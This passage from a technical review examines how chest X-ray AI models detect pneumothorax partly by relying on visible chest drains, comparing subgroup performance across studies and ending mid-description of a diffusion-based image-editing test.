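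Elie and Coste, in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (2008), use a more technical criterion, calling the variation a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios. These measure how much a test result should change the odds of disease. For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Their data came from 1,781 French women who had a cervical smear. Among women attending for routine screening, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94%, so an abnormal smear multiplied the odds of disease by about 12. Among women referred by doctors after an earlier abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%, so an abnormal result multiplied the odds by only 2.3. A doctor who used the screening ratio in the referral clinic would greatly overestimate how much an abnormal result raises the odds of disease.

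The criterion is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the positive and negative likelihood ratios of a useful test with two possible results together determine its sensitivity and specificity. Any change in sensitivity or specificity therefore changes at least one of the ratios. In practice, the question is whether the change is large enough to detect and to affect a decision.

In routine practice, the pathologists in the smear study knew the woman's history. When two pathologists reread the smears without it and settled their disagreements, the difference between the settings shrank. Sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the referral clinic, and specificity was 92% and 77%. After adjustment for other factors, the setting no longer had a significant effect on the likelihood ratios. Elie and Coste conclude that knowing the history had influenced the routine readings. The pathologists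 seem to have called a smear abnormal more readily if they knew that an earlier one had been abnormal, much as a model might give a higher score to a film with a drain.

### Where a trained model differs

Spectrum bias and hidden stratification both arise because a test's average performance depends on the mix of cases, but they differ in how much is known about that mix. Lachs and colleagues could split their results because the doctors had recorded each patient's symptoms. *Spectrum bias* (2008), an article for family doctors, advises researchers to evaluate a test in all relevant subgroups or, if they can't, to be explicit about the case mix. Researchers can follow this advice only if they know the relevant subgroups, and the labels in the large X-ray archives don't separate pneumothoraces with a drain from those without. Even a good list of subgroups can go out of date because, as Oakden-Rayner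 and colleagues point out, new treatments leave new visible traces.

The two ideas can also lead to opposite expectations about which patients are easy to diagnose. In the older studies, sicker patients were easier to diagnose because their disease was more visible. But a drain lets air out, so a treated patient's film may show less air than the film that led to the diagnosis. If only the amount of air mattered, a model should do worse on the later film. If it does better, the drain is a plausible reason. This isn't conclusive, because doctors tend to put drains into patients with larger pneumothoraces. A fair comparison would need films with similar amounts of air.

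A more basic difference is that the mix of patients can change a trained model itself, but not a dipstick. The manufacturer has fixed the dipstick's chemistry before the study, so an unusual group of patients can only distort the estimate of how good it is. A model can learn from its training patients to rely on chest drains. Testing it on untreated patients would then give the right estimate for them, but would not make the model any better at finding their pneumothoraces.

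The older literature covers tests built from data. Usher-Smith and colleagues include risk scores, such as those for heart disease, and recommend developing a score on one broad group of patients and evaluating it on another. People usually choose a risk score's inputs, such as age and blood pressure, one by one, so they can leave out past treatment. Leaving out treatment is harder when the chest drain is part of the image.

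Drains also undermine another rule that Ransohoff and Feinstein proposed in 1978, that researchers should interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, likewise say that people carrying out a test must not know the result of the reference test that establishes the diagnosis. Researchers can largely keep the diagnosis from a human reader by withholding the patient's notes, but a drain put in for a pneumothorax reveals part of it in the image itself.

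In a contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.994 on 129 slides, while 11 pathologists working at a realistic speed averaged 0.810. Newman and Kohn argue that an unusual mix of slides could invalidate this comparison only if the slides were unrealistically hard for humans but easy for algorithms. They doubt the slides were like this, because a pathologist who spent 30 hours on them scored 0.966. Chest films with a faint pneumothorax and an obvious drain could fit that description, if the radiologist is looking for the edge of the lung and the model has learned to detect the drain.

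### Rescoring X-ray models by patients' earlier notes

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, applied the idea behind the dipstick study to chest X-rays. They estimated a probability from the discharge summaries of each patient's earlier hospital stays instead of asking doctors for one. They used films from MIMIC-CXR and left out everything written during the current stay. Language models converted the summaries into numbers, and a classifier used these to predict the new film's label without using the image itself.

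For pneumothorax, a model using only the text of the notes had an AUROC of 0.712. In a simpler version based on word counts, the most useful words included "pneumothorax", "tube", "pigtail" (a type of small drain) and "vats" (keyhole chest surgery). The team then trained a standard image model, which had an AUROC of 0.879 for pneumothorax, and grouped its test films by the risk estimated from the notes.

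| Risk according to earlier notes | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.862 | 27% | 97% |
| Middle half | 0.880 | 43% | 97% |
| Highest quarter | 0.842 | 60% | 89% |

The sensitivities and specificities use one threshold for everyone, and they shift in the same direction as the dipstick's. The AUROC barely changes, and the difference between the lowest and highest quarters isn't statistically significant for pneumothorax, though it is for several other findings. When Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to keep specificity at 95%, the sensitivities were 43%, 51% and 45%. The model therefore seems to give higher scores to high-risk patients whether or not they have a pneumothorax. Wang and colleagues suggest that X-ray models may be most useful for finding unexpected disease in low-risk patients, but with a shared threshold this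 model would miss nearly three-quarters of the pneumothoraces in those patients.

Wang and colleagues also matched each positive film with a negative one from a patient with nearly the same estimated risk, so that inferring the patient's history would not help a model. The AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 to 0.722. Since the matching kept nearly all the positive films, the drop came from changing the negatives. In a less drastic test, they kept all the films but gave more weight to surprising ones, such as a pneumothorax in a patient with a low estimated risk. Performance fell for all 13 findings they studied, but the drop was significant for only six.

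The matching would tend to pair films of the same patient, because all the films from one hospital stay share the same earlier notes and so have the same estimated risk. That may be why the AUROC on the matched films, 0.722, is so far below the AUROC in any of the three risk groups. One film might show a little air beside a drain, and the other the same drain a day later with the air gone. A model that relied on drains could not tell these films apart, but a careful radiologist would also find it hard. Wang and colleagues leave open both the possibility that the model relies on irrelevant features that go with a high risk and the possibility that the negative films from high-risk patients are harder to classify.

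The study did not link the estimated risk to anything visible in the films, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to drains. It also includes only patients with an earlier discharge summary, so it excludes anyone who arrives with a first pneumothorax and no previous stay at that hospital.

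## The error audit that exposed the chest-drain gap

A radiologist discovered the chest-drain gap by looking at the films. In December 2017, Oakden-Rayner, who later led the work on hidden stratification, wrote a blog post about label errors in ChestX-ray14, which had come out that year. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints one picture from the post. It shows films labelled "atelectasis" (collapse of part of a lung), with red boxes around the wrong labels and orange boxes around the doubtful ones.

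### Checking the labels by eye

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) turned this into a systematic check of ChestX-ray14 and of the bone and joint X-rays that the hidden-stratification paper also used. After browsing about 100 films per label to learn what they contained, Oakden-Rayner drew a fresh random sample of 50 per label from ChestX-ray14, about 700 films, and judged whether each showed the finding on its label. Oakden-Rayner applied two rules, a permissive one that counted anything that could plausibly be the finding and a stricter one closer to what a radiologist would report in practice.

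| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, stricter rule | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The published figures are for the labelling software on a different collection, so the comparison isn't exact. But the software seems to have extracted findings from the reports fairly well, and the larger problem is that reports omit some of what a film shows. Radiologists leave out findings that are already known, and some reports only note that nothing has changed since the last film. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, later compared the labels with three sets that experts had made by looking at ChestX-ray14 films, and found moderate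 agreement at best.

The pneumothorax label's high accuracy in the table, 90% of positive films, depends on films that show a chest drain. These made up 80% of the positive films, and the label was right for only 60% of the rest, so it must have been right for about 98% of the films with drains. Yet Oakden-Rayner noted that films with drains often showed no other sign of a pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked. The review must therefore have accepted many labels because of the drain alone, on the reasoning that a patient with a drain technically "has a pneumothorax". Oakden-Rayner doubted that a model could learn much from such films "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

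The 60% figure is rough. If it comes from the 50 relabelled films, only ten of those had no drain, and the label was right for six of the ten. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

The review also shows that about 7% of the patients in ChestX-ray14 have more than ten films each, and that together they account for 45% of the collection. Oakden-Rayner suspected that many of them were in intensive care and had an X-ray every day.

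Developers usually test a model on films from the same collection they trained it on, with labels from the same software. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2022) points out that such a model can do badly in a hospital and still test unreasonably well, because the test labels contain the same errors the model has learned to reproduce.

### Reading one model's mistakes

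The next step was to look at a trained model. *CheXNet* (2017) had described a 121-layer network trained on ChestX-ray14. The network beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on one measure of accuracy and set new records for all 14 findings. Zech's *reproduce-chexnet* (2018), a public copy, included the trained network. A later retraining of this copy had an AUROC of 0.878 for pneumothorax, against 0.889 for the original, so the copy is a reasonable stand-in.

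Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used Zech's network unchanged. A radiologist carried out an error audit, looking through examples of the network's false alarms and misses for a pattern, and noticed that pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the misses. To measure the effect, Oakden-Rayner labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

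| Pneumothorax films | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Both subgroup AUROCs differed significantly from the overall one. Even at a specificity of 50%, where the model flags half the films labelled as having no pneumothorax, it missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones. If 80% of the positives had a drain, as the paper reports, undrained cases would account for nearly four-fifths of the misses, which fits what the radiologist had noticed. A simple clustering algorithm run on the same positives also separated a mostly drained group from a more error-prone group with few drains.

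The audit required someone who understood the clinical significance of a chest drain, but not a new model or a predefined list of subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that the method can find only effects large enough for a person to notice in a modest number of images. The audit could easily have missed a rarer subgroup or one without such an obvious marker.

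The paper also gives positive predictive values of 0.90 for films with drains and 0.60 for films without, but it isn't clear what these describe. A model's predictive value depends on the threshold, and the paper doesn't give one for these figures. Calculating separate values for films with and without drains would also require knowing which false alarms showed a drain, and the drain labels Oakden-Rayner later shared seem to cover almost only positive films. The earlier label review had the same three numbers, with drains in 80% of positives, labels 90% correct overall and 60% correct without a drain. The predictive values may therefore be label accuracies carried over from that review, not measures of the model's performance.

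### Do the figures add up?

With drains in 80% of positives, the weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs is

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906

but the published overall figure is 0.87. Working backwards, the three AUROCs imply that about 59% of the positives had drains. The three sensitivities imply about 64%. Rounding can't rescue the 80%: allowing for it, the AUROCs fit any share from 53% to 65%, and the sensitivities any share from 57% to 71%.

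A later count falls inside both ranges: in the official test split of ChestX-ray14, as Pedersen and colleagues used it, 1,692 of the 2,665 positive films (63%) have drains. The audit used a somewhat different set of films. *Individual predictions matter* (Zech, Forde and Littman, 2019) describes a split for the CheXNet copy of 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, which would put roughly 1,060 pneumothorax films in the test set.

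The 80% may have come from the same label review as the predictive values. If the true share were 63%, even a sample as small as 50 films would include 40 or more with drains only about once in a hundred times by chance. Different labellers might account for some of the remaining difference, since a radiologist may spot small drains that others miss. The subgroup scores may also have used different negatives, in which case the simple average would no longer apply, but this seems unlikely if nobody had labelled the negatives for drains.

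The number of labelled films doesn't settle the matter either. Cheplygina and colleagues received the radiologist's drain labels for 1,592 films, which is 30% of the 5,302 pneumothorax films in the collection. That is too many for Zech's test set and too few for the official one. It would fit Zech's tuning and test films combined, but this is a guess. Neither the paper nor Zech's description of the split explains the mismatch.

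The gap between the AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the drain share, because each figure comes from one subgroup. The share affects how the two combine and how the gap can be explained. If undrained cases made up about 40% of the positives instead of 20%, they were hardly rare, and a lack of examples is a less likely explanation for the model's poor performance on them.

### Other explanations for the gap

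A more serious problem is that the test labels were probably wrong for many of the undrained films. The audit added drain labels, but the paper doesn't mention correcting the pneumothorax labels. Suppose only 60% of the undrained positives really showed a pneumothorax, as in the label review. The other 40% would be negatives mislabelled as positive, and a good detector would rank them no higher than other negatives, giving an AUROC of 0.5 on those films. The published 0.77 would then be a weighted average of 0.95 on the real cases and 0.5 on the mislabelled ones, and the model would be as good on untreated pneumothorax as on treated.

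That is an extreme case. The 60% is uncertain, and the mislabelled films probably include some that look suspicious, which the model would tend to score above other negatives. If 75% of the labels were right and the mislabelled films had an AUROC of 0.65, the AUROC for real cases would be 0.81. The audit doesn't show how much of the gap comes from label errors, which could account for anything from a small part to all of it.

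The undrained pneumothoraces may also have been smaller, and so harder to see, because doctors tend to leave small ones alone. A model that ignored drains, like the imaginary "lung only" model, could then still do worse on the undrained films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, whereas drains are easy to recognise, and that this may exaggerate the difference in performance. The audit did not grade the pneumothoraces by size, so it can't distinguish a model that relies on drains from one that is worse at detecting small pneumothoraces. That would require films labelled for both size and drains.

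The score on the drained films is better evidence of a shortcut than the gap is. If a drained film shows no air, a model that detects only air can do no better than chance on it. Even if it scored perfectly on the rest, such a model could reach 0.94 only if at most 12% of the drained films showed no air. The label review includes no count, but the radiologist found that drained films "often" showed nothing but the drain, which presumably means more than 12%. Some faint air may have been invisible in the reduced images the radiologist used, but the network used reduced images too. It therefore probably relied on some other clue. The drain is the obvious candidate, though other tubes or signs of recent surgery could also have helped.

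The drain labels came from one person, but this matters less because *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the audit's result with labels obtained in a completely different way. The team, which worked with radiologists, searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", trained a network to recognise drains from the results, and ran it on ChestX-ray14. Drains also seem fairly easy to label. Two of the researchers who worked with Cheplygina had no medical training, but a drain detector trained on their labels had an AUROC of about 0.9 on films that the radiologist had labelled.

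It was also a single trained network, and retraining it could have produced somewhat different scores. Zech and colleagues retrained the CheXNet copy 50 times, changing only the order of the training films. The AUROC for pneumothorax averaged 0.873 and nearly always stayed within a band 0.012 wide. Scores for individual films varied much more, with a typical film's highest pneumothorax score about 24 times its lowest. The researchers didn't split the results by drain, so the undrained AUROC may have varied more than the overall one. But a gap of 0.17 is far larger than retraining is likely to produce. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, also found a gap in the same direction when they tested other models on films with the radiologist's labels.

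### Are treated pneumothoraces harmless?

The clinical argument depends on undrained cases mattering more than drained ones. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that untreated pneumothoraces are life-threatening, while treated ones are "usually benign", with much less risk of harm. In the 2020 version, they dropped "usually" and described treated cases as having almost no risk of harm.

The earlier wording is closer to clinical practice, since air can return despite a drain and many small untreated pneumothoraces heal by themselves. The two groups differ more reliably in whether anyone knows about the pneumothorax, and a patient may go home if nobody has noticed it. The team was therefore right to put the undrained films first for a tool meant to find new cases.

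The high score on drained films doesn't make the model useful for follow-up either. A doctor checking a treated patient wants to know whether the air has gone, but the AUROC of 0.94 came from comparing drained positives with all negatives, most of which probably had no drain. A fair test would compare drained films that still show air with drained films that don't. The ChestX-ray14 labels don't allow that test as they stand, because many films are labelled "pneumothorax" when the drain is the only sign left.

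## Replications on X-rays labelled for drains

The gap found in the original audit is open to doubt because the undrained pneumothoraces may have been smaller than the drained ones, and many of their labels may have been wrong. Researchers at the university hospital in Munich built a collection that helps with both problems, because people checked every film for a pneumothorax and a drain and recorded the size of any pneumothorax.

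### CheXNet on films from Munich

For *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues gathered 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of which showed a pneumothorax. Two fourth-year medical students annotated them, and a trainee radiologist reviewed the 10% to 20% that the students found questionable. They graded pneumothorax size by the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall: under 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm, or more than 2 cm.

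The team tested CheXNet on these films. Its AUROC for a pneumothorax on one side of the chest was 0.765, below the 0.889 reported in the paper that introduced it. It did better on pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm (0.818) than on those under 1 cm (0.722). A second network, trained on ChestX-ray14 and on films from a cancer-screening trial, scored 0.704 overall.

Drains made a bigger difference than pneumothorax size. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022), CheXNet's AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875, depending on size, when only the pneumothorax films had drains. When only the controls (films without a pneumothorax) had drains, it was 0.593 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.483 for the middle group and 0.550 for the largest. Rueckel and colleagues conclude that the network had completely lost its ability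 to tell the two kinds of film apart. That is slightly too strong for the smallest pneumothoraces, where the confidence interval (0.542 to 0.644) is above the chance level of 0.5, although an AUROC of 0.593 would still be of little use.

A network that detected only drains would have had an AUROC of 0 on this last comparison, so CheXNet must also respond to something else, presumably the air. An AUROC near 0.5 means that an untreated pneumothorax and a drain without a pneumothorax raise its score by about the same amount. Part of the drop may have another cause, because patients with a drain but no visible pneumothorax are often very ill, and some may still have a little air that is not visible on the film.

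Supine films are hard for human readers too, so Rudolph and colleagues also ran CheXNet on 563 upright films from the emergency department, none of which showed a drain or other foreign material. Three experienced radiologists decided which films showed a pneumothorax. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.719, while three trainee radiologists reached 0.964 together and three trainees from other specialties reached 0.837. People with some training could evidently see the pneumothoraces. A trainee radiologist had preselected the films, which may have favoured clear cases, but that should have helped CheXNet as well.

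### Training with the edge of the lung outlined

A second study by Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, set aside half of the Munich films for training and tested several networks on the other half. The test set had 3,062 supine films: 677 with a pneumothorax on one side, 83 with one on both sides and 2,302 controls. Drains appeared in 74.9% of the films with a one-sided pneumothorax and 12.7% of the controls.

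The one-sided cases break down by size as follows.

| Widest gap between lung and chest wall | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 203 (40%) | 69 (41%) |
| 1 to 2 cm | 162 (32%) | 46 (27%) |
| More than 2 cm | 142 (28%) | 55 (32%) |

If anything, slightly more of the undrained pneumothoraces were large, so a difference in size can't explain much of any gap on these films. The size bands are wide, though, and the undrained cases could still be fainter within each band.

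The team compared two of its own networks, which have a similar design. The first part of each network is trained to trace the edge of the collapsed lung, and the second part scores the whole film. To make the training data for the tracing part, people marked the edge of the lung and the chest wall on films with a pneumothorax and joined the marks into a polygon around the air. Expert radiologists checked the polygons.

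Algorithm 1 was trained on 112,120 public films, of which 4,992 were positive. Only 47% of the positives had an outline, and the rest had only a label taken from a report. Algorithm 2 was trained on fewer films (75,067, of which 3,993 were positive), but every positive had an outline.

| Pneumothorax films | Controls | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | All | 0.767 | 0.892 |
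| Without a drain | All | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | up to 0.856 | up to 0.974 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | about chance | better than Algorithm 1 above 1 cm |

The first three rows are AUROCs for one-sided pneumothoraces of any size. The "up to" figures are the best results among the three size groups. Weighting the second and third rows by the share of films with and without drains gives the first row almost exactly, which is not true of the original audit's figures.

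Algorithm 1 could not distinguish undrained pneumothoraces of any size from controls with drains. But such controls are too rare to account for its poor AUROC of 0.601 against all controls. If its AUROC was 0.5 against controls with drains, it must have been about 0.62 against those without. Algorithm 1 would therefore be a poor detector even in a clinic where nobody had a drain.

For Algorithm 2, the gap between drained and undrained pneumothoraces shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and it was no longer statistically significant for those larger than 1 cm. A gap remained for the smallest pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues suggest this is because some were too small to outline, so the network was trained on fewer of them.

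The team credits the outlines for the improvement, which is plausible, since an outline shows the network where the disease is. But Algorithm 2 had other advantages. More than half of its training films came from hospitals instead of public collections, and 3.4% came from the Munich hospital itself, including films with a drain and no pneumothorax. Its positives also had more reliable labels. The comparison doesn't separate these effects. It suggests that outlining half the positives isn't enough, because Algorithm 1 scored lower overall than CheXNet had on the full Munich collection, and CheXNet was trained without outlines.

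Rueckel and colleagues also hope that outlines will protect a network against misleading cues that nobody has identified, since the people drawing the outlines don't need to know what the cues are. The study tested this protection only for drains.

### Earlier checks on ChestX-ray14

Before the Munich team's study, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) followed up on the problem in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*. They trained a model at Google on more than 650,000 films and tested it partly on 1,962 films from ChestX-ray14. Panels of three radiologists labelled the test films visually and settled disagreements in anonymous online discussions. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) reported in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that more than 70% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, and that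 sensitivity fell by 13.2% on films without one.

Graf and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, used the same 1,962 films to compare this model with CheXNet and several of their own. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | All | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Majkowska and colleagues | 0.940 | not given | 0.890 |
| Graf and colleagues, whole lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
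| Graf and colleagues, four corners of the lungs | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Graf and colleagues, outlining network | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Graf and colleagues, all three combined | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |

In the CheXNet row, the gap was 0.10 with labels from radiologists who had looked at the films, compared with 0.17 in the original audit, which used labels taken from reports. We would expect this if wrong labels had caused some but not all of the original gap. The evidence is weak, though, because only 39 of the 195 pneumothorax films had no drain. With so few films, an AUROC near 0.82 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08.

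The small numbers also make the IBM team's own results hard to interpret. Its whole-lung network showed no gap, although it trained without outlines. The software first cropped each film to the lungs, which removes the part of a drain outside the chest but not the part inside. The labels still came from reports, but people had sorted the sentences in those reports by hand. The cropping or the hand-sorting might have helped, or the true gap might be too small to detect with 39 films.

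Graf and colleagues also used the distinction between treated and untreated patients to look for missed pneumothoraces. They searched 20,000 X-ray studies for cases in which the image model detected a pneumothorax, a second model detected no drain and the radiologist's report mentioned no pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the 62 matching cases and confirmed nine missed pneumothoraces.

### Foundation models on small pneumothoraces

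Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images that others can adapt to a new task. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, six medical and two general. They used 4,758 films from SIIM-ACR, the competition collection in which experts had outlined each pneumothorax. Half of the films showed one.

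The team adapted each model in two ways. One method kept the foundation model frozen and trained only a single layer on top, which measures how useful the existing features are. The other, fine-tuning, trained the whole network. The team then measured the share of the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, 457 with a drain and 138 without, that each model detected.

| Model | Frozen, drain | Frozen, no drain | Fine-tuned, drain | Fine-tuned, no drain |
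|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.964 | 0.720 |
| Ark+ | 0.939 | 0.483 | 0.922 | 0.586 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.956 | 0.469 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.935 | 0.517 | 0.944 | 0.379 |

Frozen MedImageInsight had an overall AUROC of 0.958 but missed half of the small undrained pneumothoraces. These made up only 6% of the positive films, so they barely affected the overall score. Fine-tuning raised MedImageInsight's sensitivity on them to 0.720 and also improved Ark+'s. Sensitivity fell in the other six models, but none of the drops was significant. An ordinary network trained from scratch had a sensitivity of 0.911 on small drained cases and 0.464 on small undrained ones, so the foundation models had no clear advantage here unless fine-tuning helped.

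The frozen models' results on undrained films are sensitivities, so Li and colleagues aren't quite right to describe them as no better than random guessing. Detecting half of the cases is chance performance only if the model also flags half of the healthy films, and models with overall AUROCs around 0.96 almost certainly flagged far fewer. The study doesn't report false alarms separately for films with and without drains. Each figure is the median of five test rounds, each with about 28 small undrained cases, and for frozen MedImageInsight the reported interval runs from 0.286 to 0.640.

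The more convincing evidence comes from a second task, in which the same models had to outline the air. Li and colleagues scored the overlap with the experts' outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). All the models did badly on small pneumothoraces, but after fine-tuning, every one did slightly better on undrained films than on drained ones. So did the network trained from scratch, which scored 0.308 without a drain and 0.248 with one. Fainter pneumothoraces should be harder to outline, so these scores suggest that faintness doesn't explain why the models failed to flag undrained pneumothoraces far more often than drained ones. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers relied on the drain.

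SIIM-ACR provides further evidence against the objection about size. Pneumothoraces without a drain made up 23% of the smallest quarter and 29% of the largest, so they tended to be slightly bigger than those with one. SIIM-ACR took its films from ChestX-ray14, the collection used in the original audit. The two collections aren't perfectly matched, because experts can outline only visible air, and ChestX-ray14 may include fainter cases.

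### Models trained on images and reports

CLIP-type models learn from pairs of images and reports to place each image close to its own report in a shared numerical space. They can then classify a film without further training, by comparing it with short phrases. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) used six such models to compare ChestX-ray14 films with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings".

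Five of the six models did better on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures what share of flagged X-rays show a pneumothorax as the model finds more of the cases. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC for pneumothorax of only 0.45 on another collection, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it had little performance to lose on X-rays without drains.

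Pedersen and colleagues later tested MedCLIP, one of the five, on the same collection and found a gap of only 0.03 in AUROC. But they trained a classification layer on top of the frozen image network instead of comparing X-rays with phrases, and they measured performance differently, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the model had improved.

Researchers have examined this problem less in newer models that answer questions about an image in words. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that Lingshu found 67% of pneumothoraces in a sample from ChestX-ray14 and 86% in one from SIIM-ACR, while MedGemma found 38% and 47%. About 74% of the pneumothorax films that Li and colleagues used from SIIM-ACR have a drain, but the paper treats the collection as free of the drain problem because radiologists outlined the air. Those outlines show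 that air is visible but don't rule out a drain. The paper doesn't split its results by drain, so it is unclear how many untreated pneumothoraces Lingshu would find.

### Drain labels from non-experts

Comparing a model's results on X-rays with and without drains requires drain labels. For Cheplygina and colleagues, two researchers without medical training labelled the drains after reading guidelines and studying examples labelled by a radiologist. They independently rated 3,709 pneumothorax films from ChestX-ray14 on a scale from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain). Both were certain about most of the films, and the team kept 3,543 labels. The public dataset NEATX combines these with labels for four kinds of tube on another 1,011 films from PadChest.

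The labels seem fairly good. Their agreement with PadChest's existing drain labels was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, Cheplygina and colleagues recommend such labels only for training and warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

Random mistakes in drain labels make a gap look smaller, because each group then contains some films that belong in the other. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. If 90% of the pneumothorax films labelled "drain" really have one, and 80% of those labelled "no drain" really have none, the measured figures are

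0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.92

0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.80

so a true gap of 0.17 looks like 0.12. This assumes that both groups face the same controls and that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores. In practice, people and software are most likely to overlook thin or partly hidden drains, which may also affect the model less, so the gap might shrink by less than this.

Mistakes in the controls' drain labels can have the opposite effect. The ChestX-ray14 part of NEATX covers only films with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a drain detector on it and used the detector to label the controls. Pedersen and colleagues reused these labels and reported that the detector had marked drains in 46% of the test controls. The share was 13% in Munich and 11% among the SIIM-ACR controls that Li and colleagues used. Many of the ChestX-ray14 detections are probably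 false positives, although the test films may also come from sicker patients. Pedersen and colleagues inspected some of the images and found that the detector also misses real drains.

If most of the controls labelled "drain" don't have one, the "drain" group mostly compares drained pneumothoraces with undrained controls instead of drained ones. That is the easiest test for a model that relies on drains, so its score on this group would be too high and the gap too wide. Labelling errors among the positives would narrow the gap. Telling which effect is larger for MedCLIP would require better labels.

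Kina and Petersen dealt with uncertain labels by discarding them. They kept a film only if their detector's score was above the 90th percentile or below the 10th percentile of scores on a validation set. This should remove many labelling errors, but it also removes many faint drains, so the results apply to films on which a drain is either obvious or clearly absent.

### Why the size of the gap varies

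The training method greatly affects the size of the gap. On the same Munich films, the gap was almost three times as large for Algorithm 1 as for Algorithm 2. Most other comparisons between studies involve several differences at once, including how the researchers measured the gap. For example, frozen MedImageInsight had a gap of 0.47 in sensitivity and Algorithm 1 had a gap of 0.17 in AUROC, but we can't tell from these figures which model relies more on drains, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. Li and colleagues also looked only at small pneumothoraces, for which a drain is most likely to decide the result.

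The gap also depends on the share of controls with drains, so it will tend to differ between hospitals with many surgical patients and those with few. Human readers' performance varies between collections too. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, report that the same radiologists found about 79% of pneumothoraces on ChestX-ray14 films but only 52% on films from a network of Apollo hospitals. They attribute this to harder cases in the second collection but don't say how many of those patients had drains.

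The gap can also reverse. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, used an AI coding agent to build a pneumothorax model that would not rely on drains. It detected 68% of pneumothoraces on films without a drain and 55% on films with one. Patients with drains may have had less air left to see, and a model that ignores the drain cannot use it to compensate. Alternatively, the training may have overcorrected, so that a drain lowers the model's score. The agent wrote in its user guidance that the model is not validated for patients who already have a drain.

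## Experiments that test whether the drain itself drives the prediction

Films with a chest drain can differ from films without one in many other ways, so a gap in performance between them can't prove that a model uses the drain. A better test changes only the drain or the pneumothorax and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have done this by editing films and by choosing which films to train a model on.

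### Removing the air but keeping the drain

Realistic edits usually rely on a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to estimate that noise. Removing the estimated noise step by step can then turn pure noise into a new image.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to erase pneumothoraces from films that also showed a drain. The method works as follows:

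1. Add noise to the film step by step, recording what it would take to recover the original.
2. Remove the noise step by step, using the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard description of a normal film. The prompt steers the result only inside an "edit" mask, which covers the pneumothorax.
3. After each step, restore the original content inside a "keep" mask, which covers the drain.
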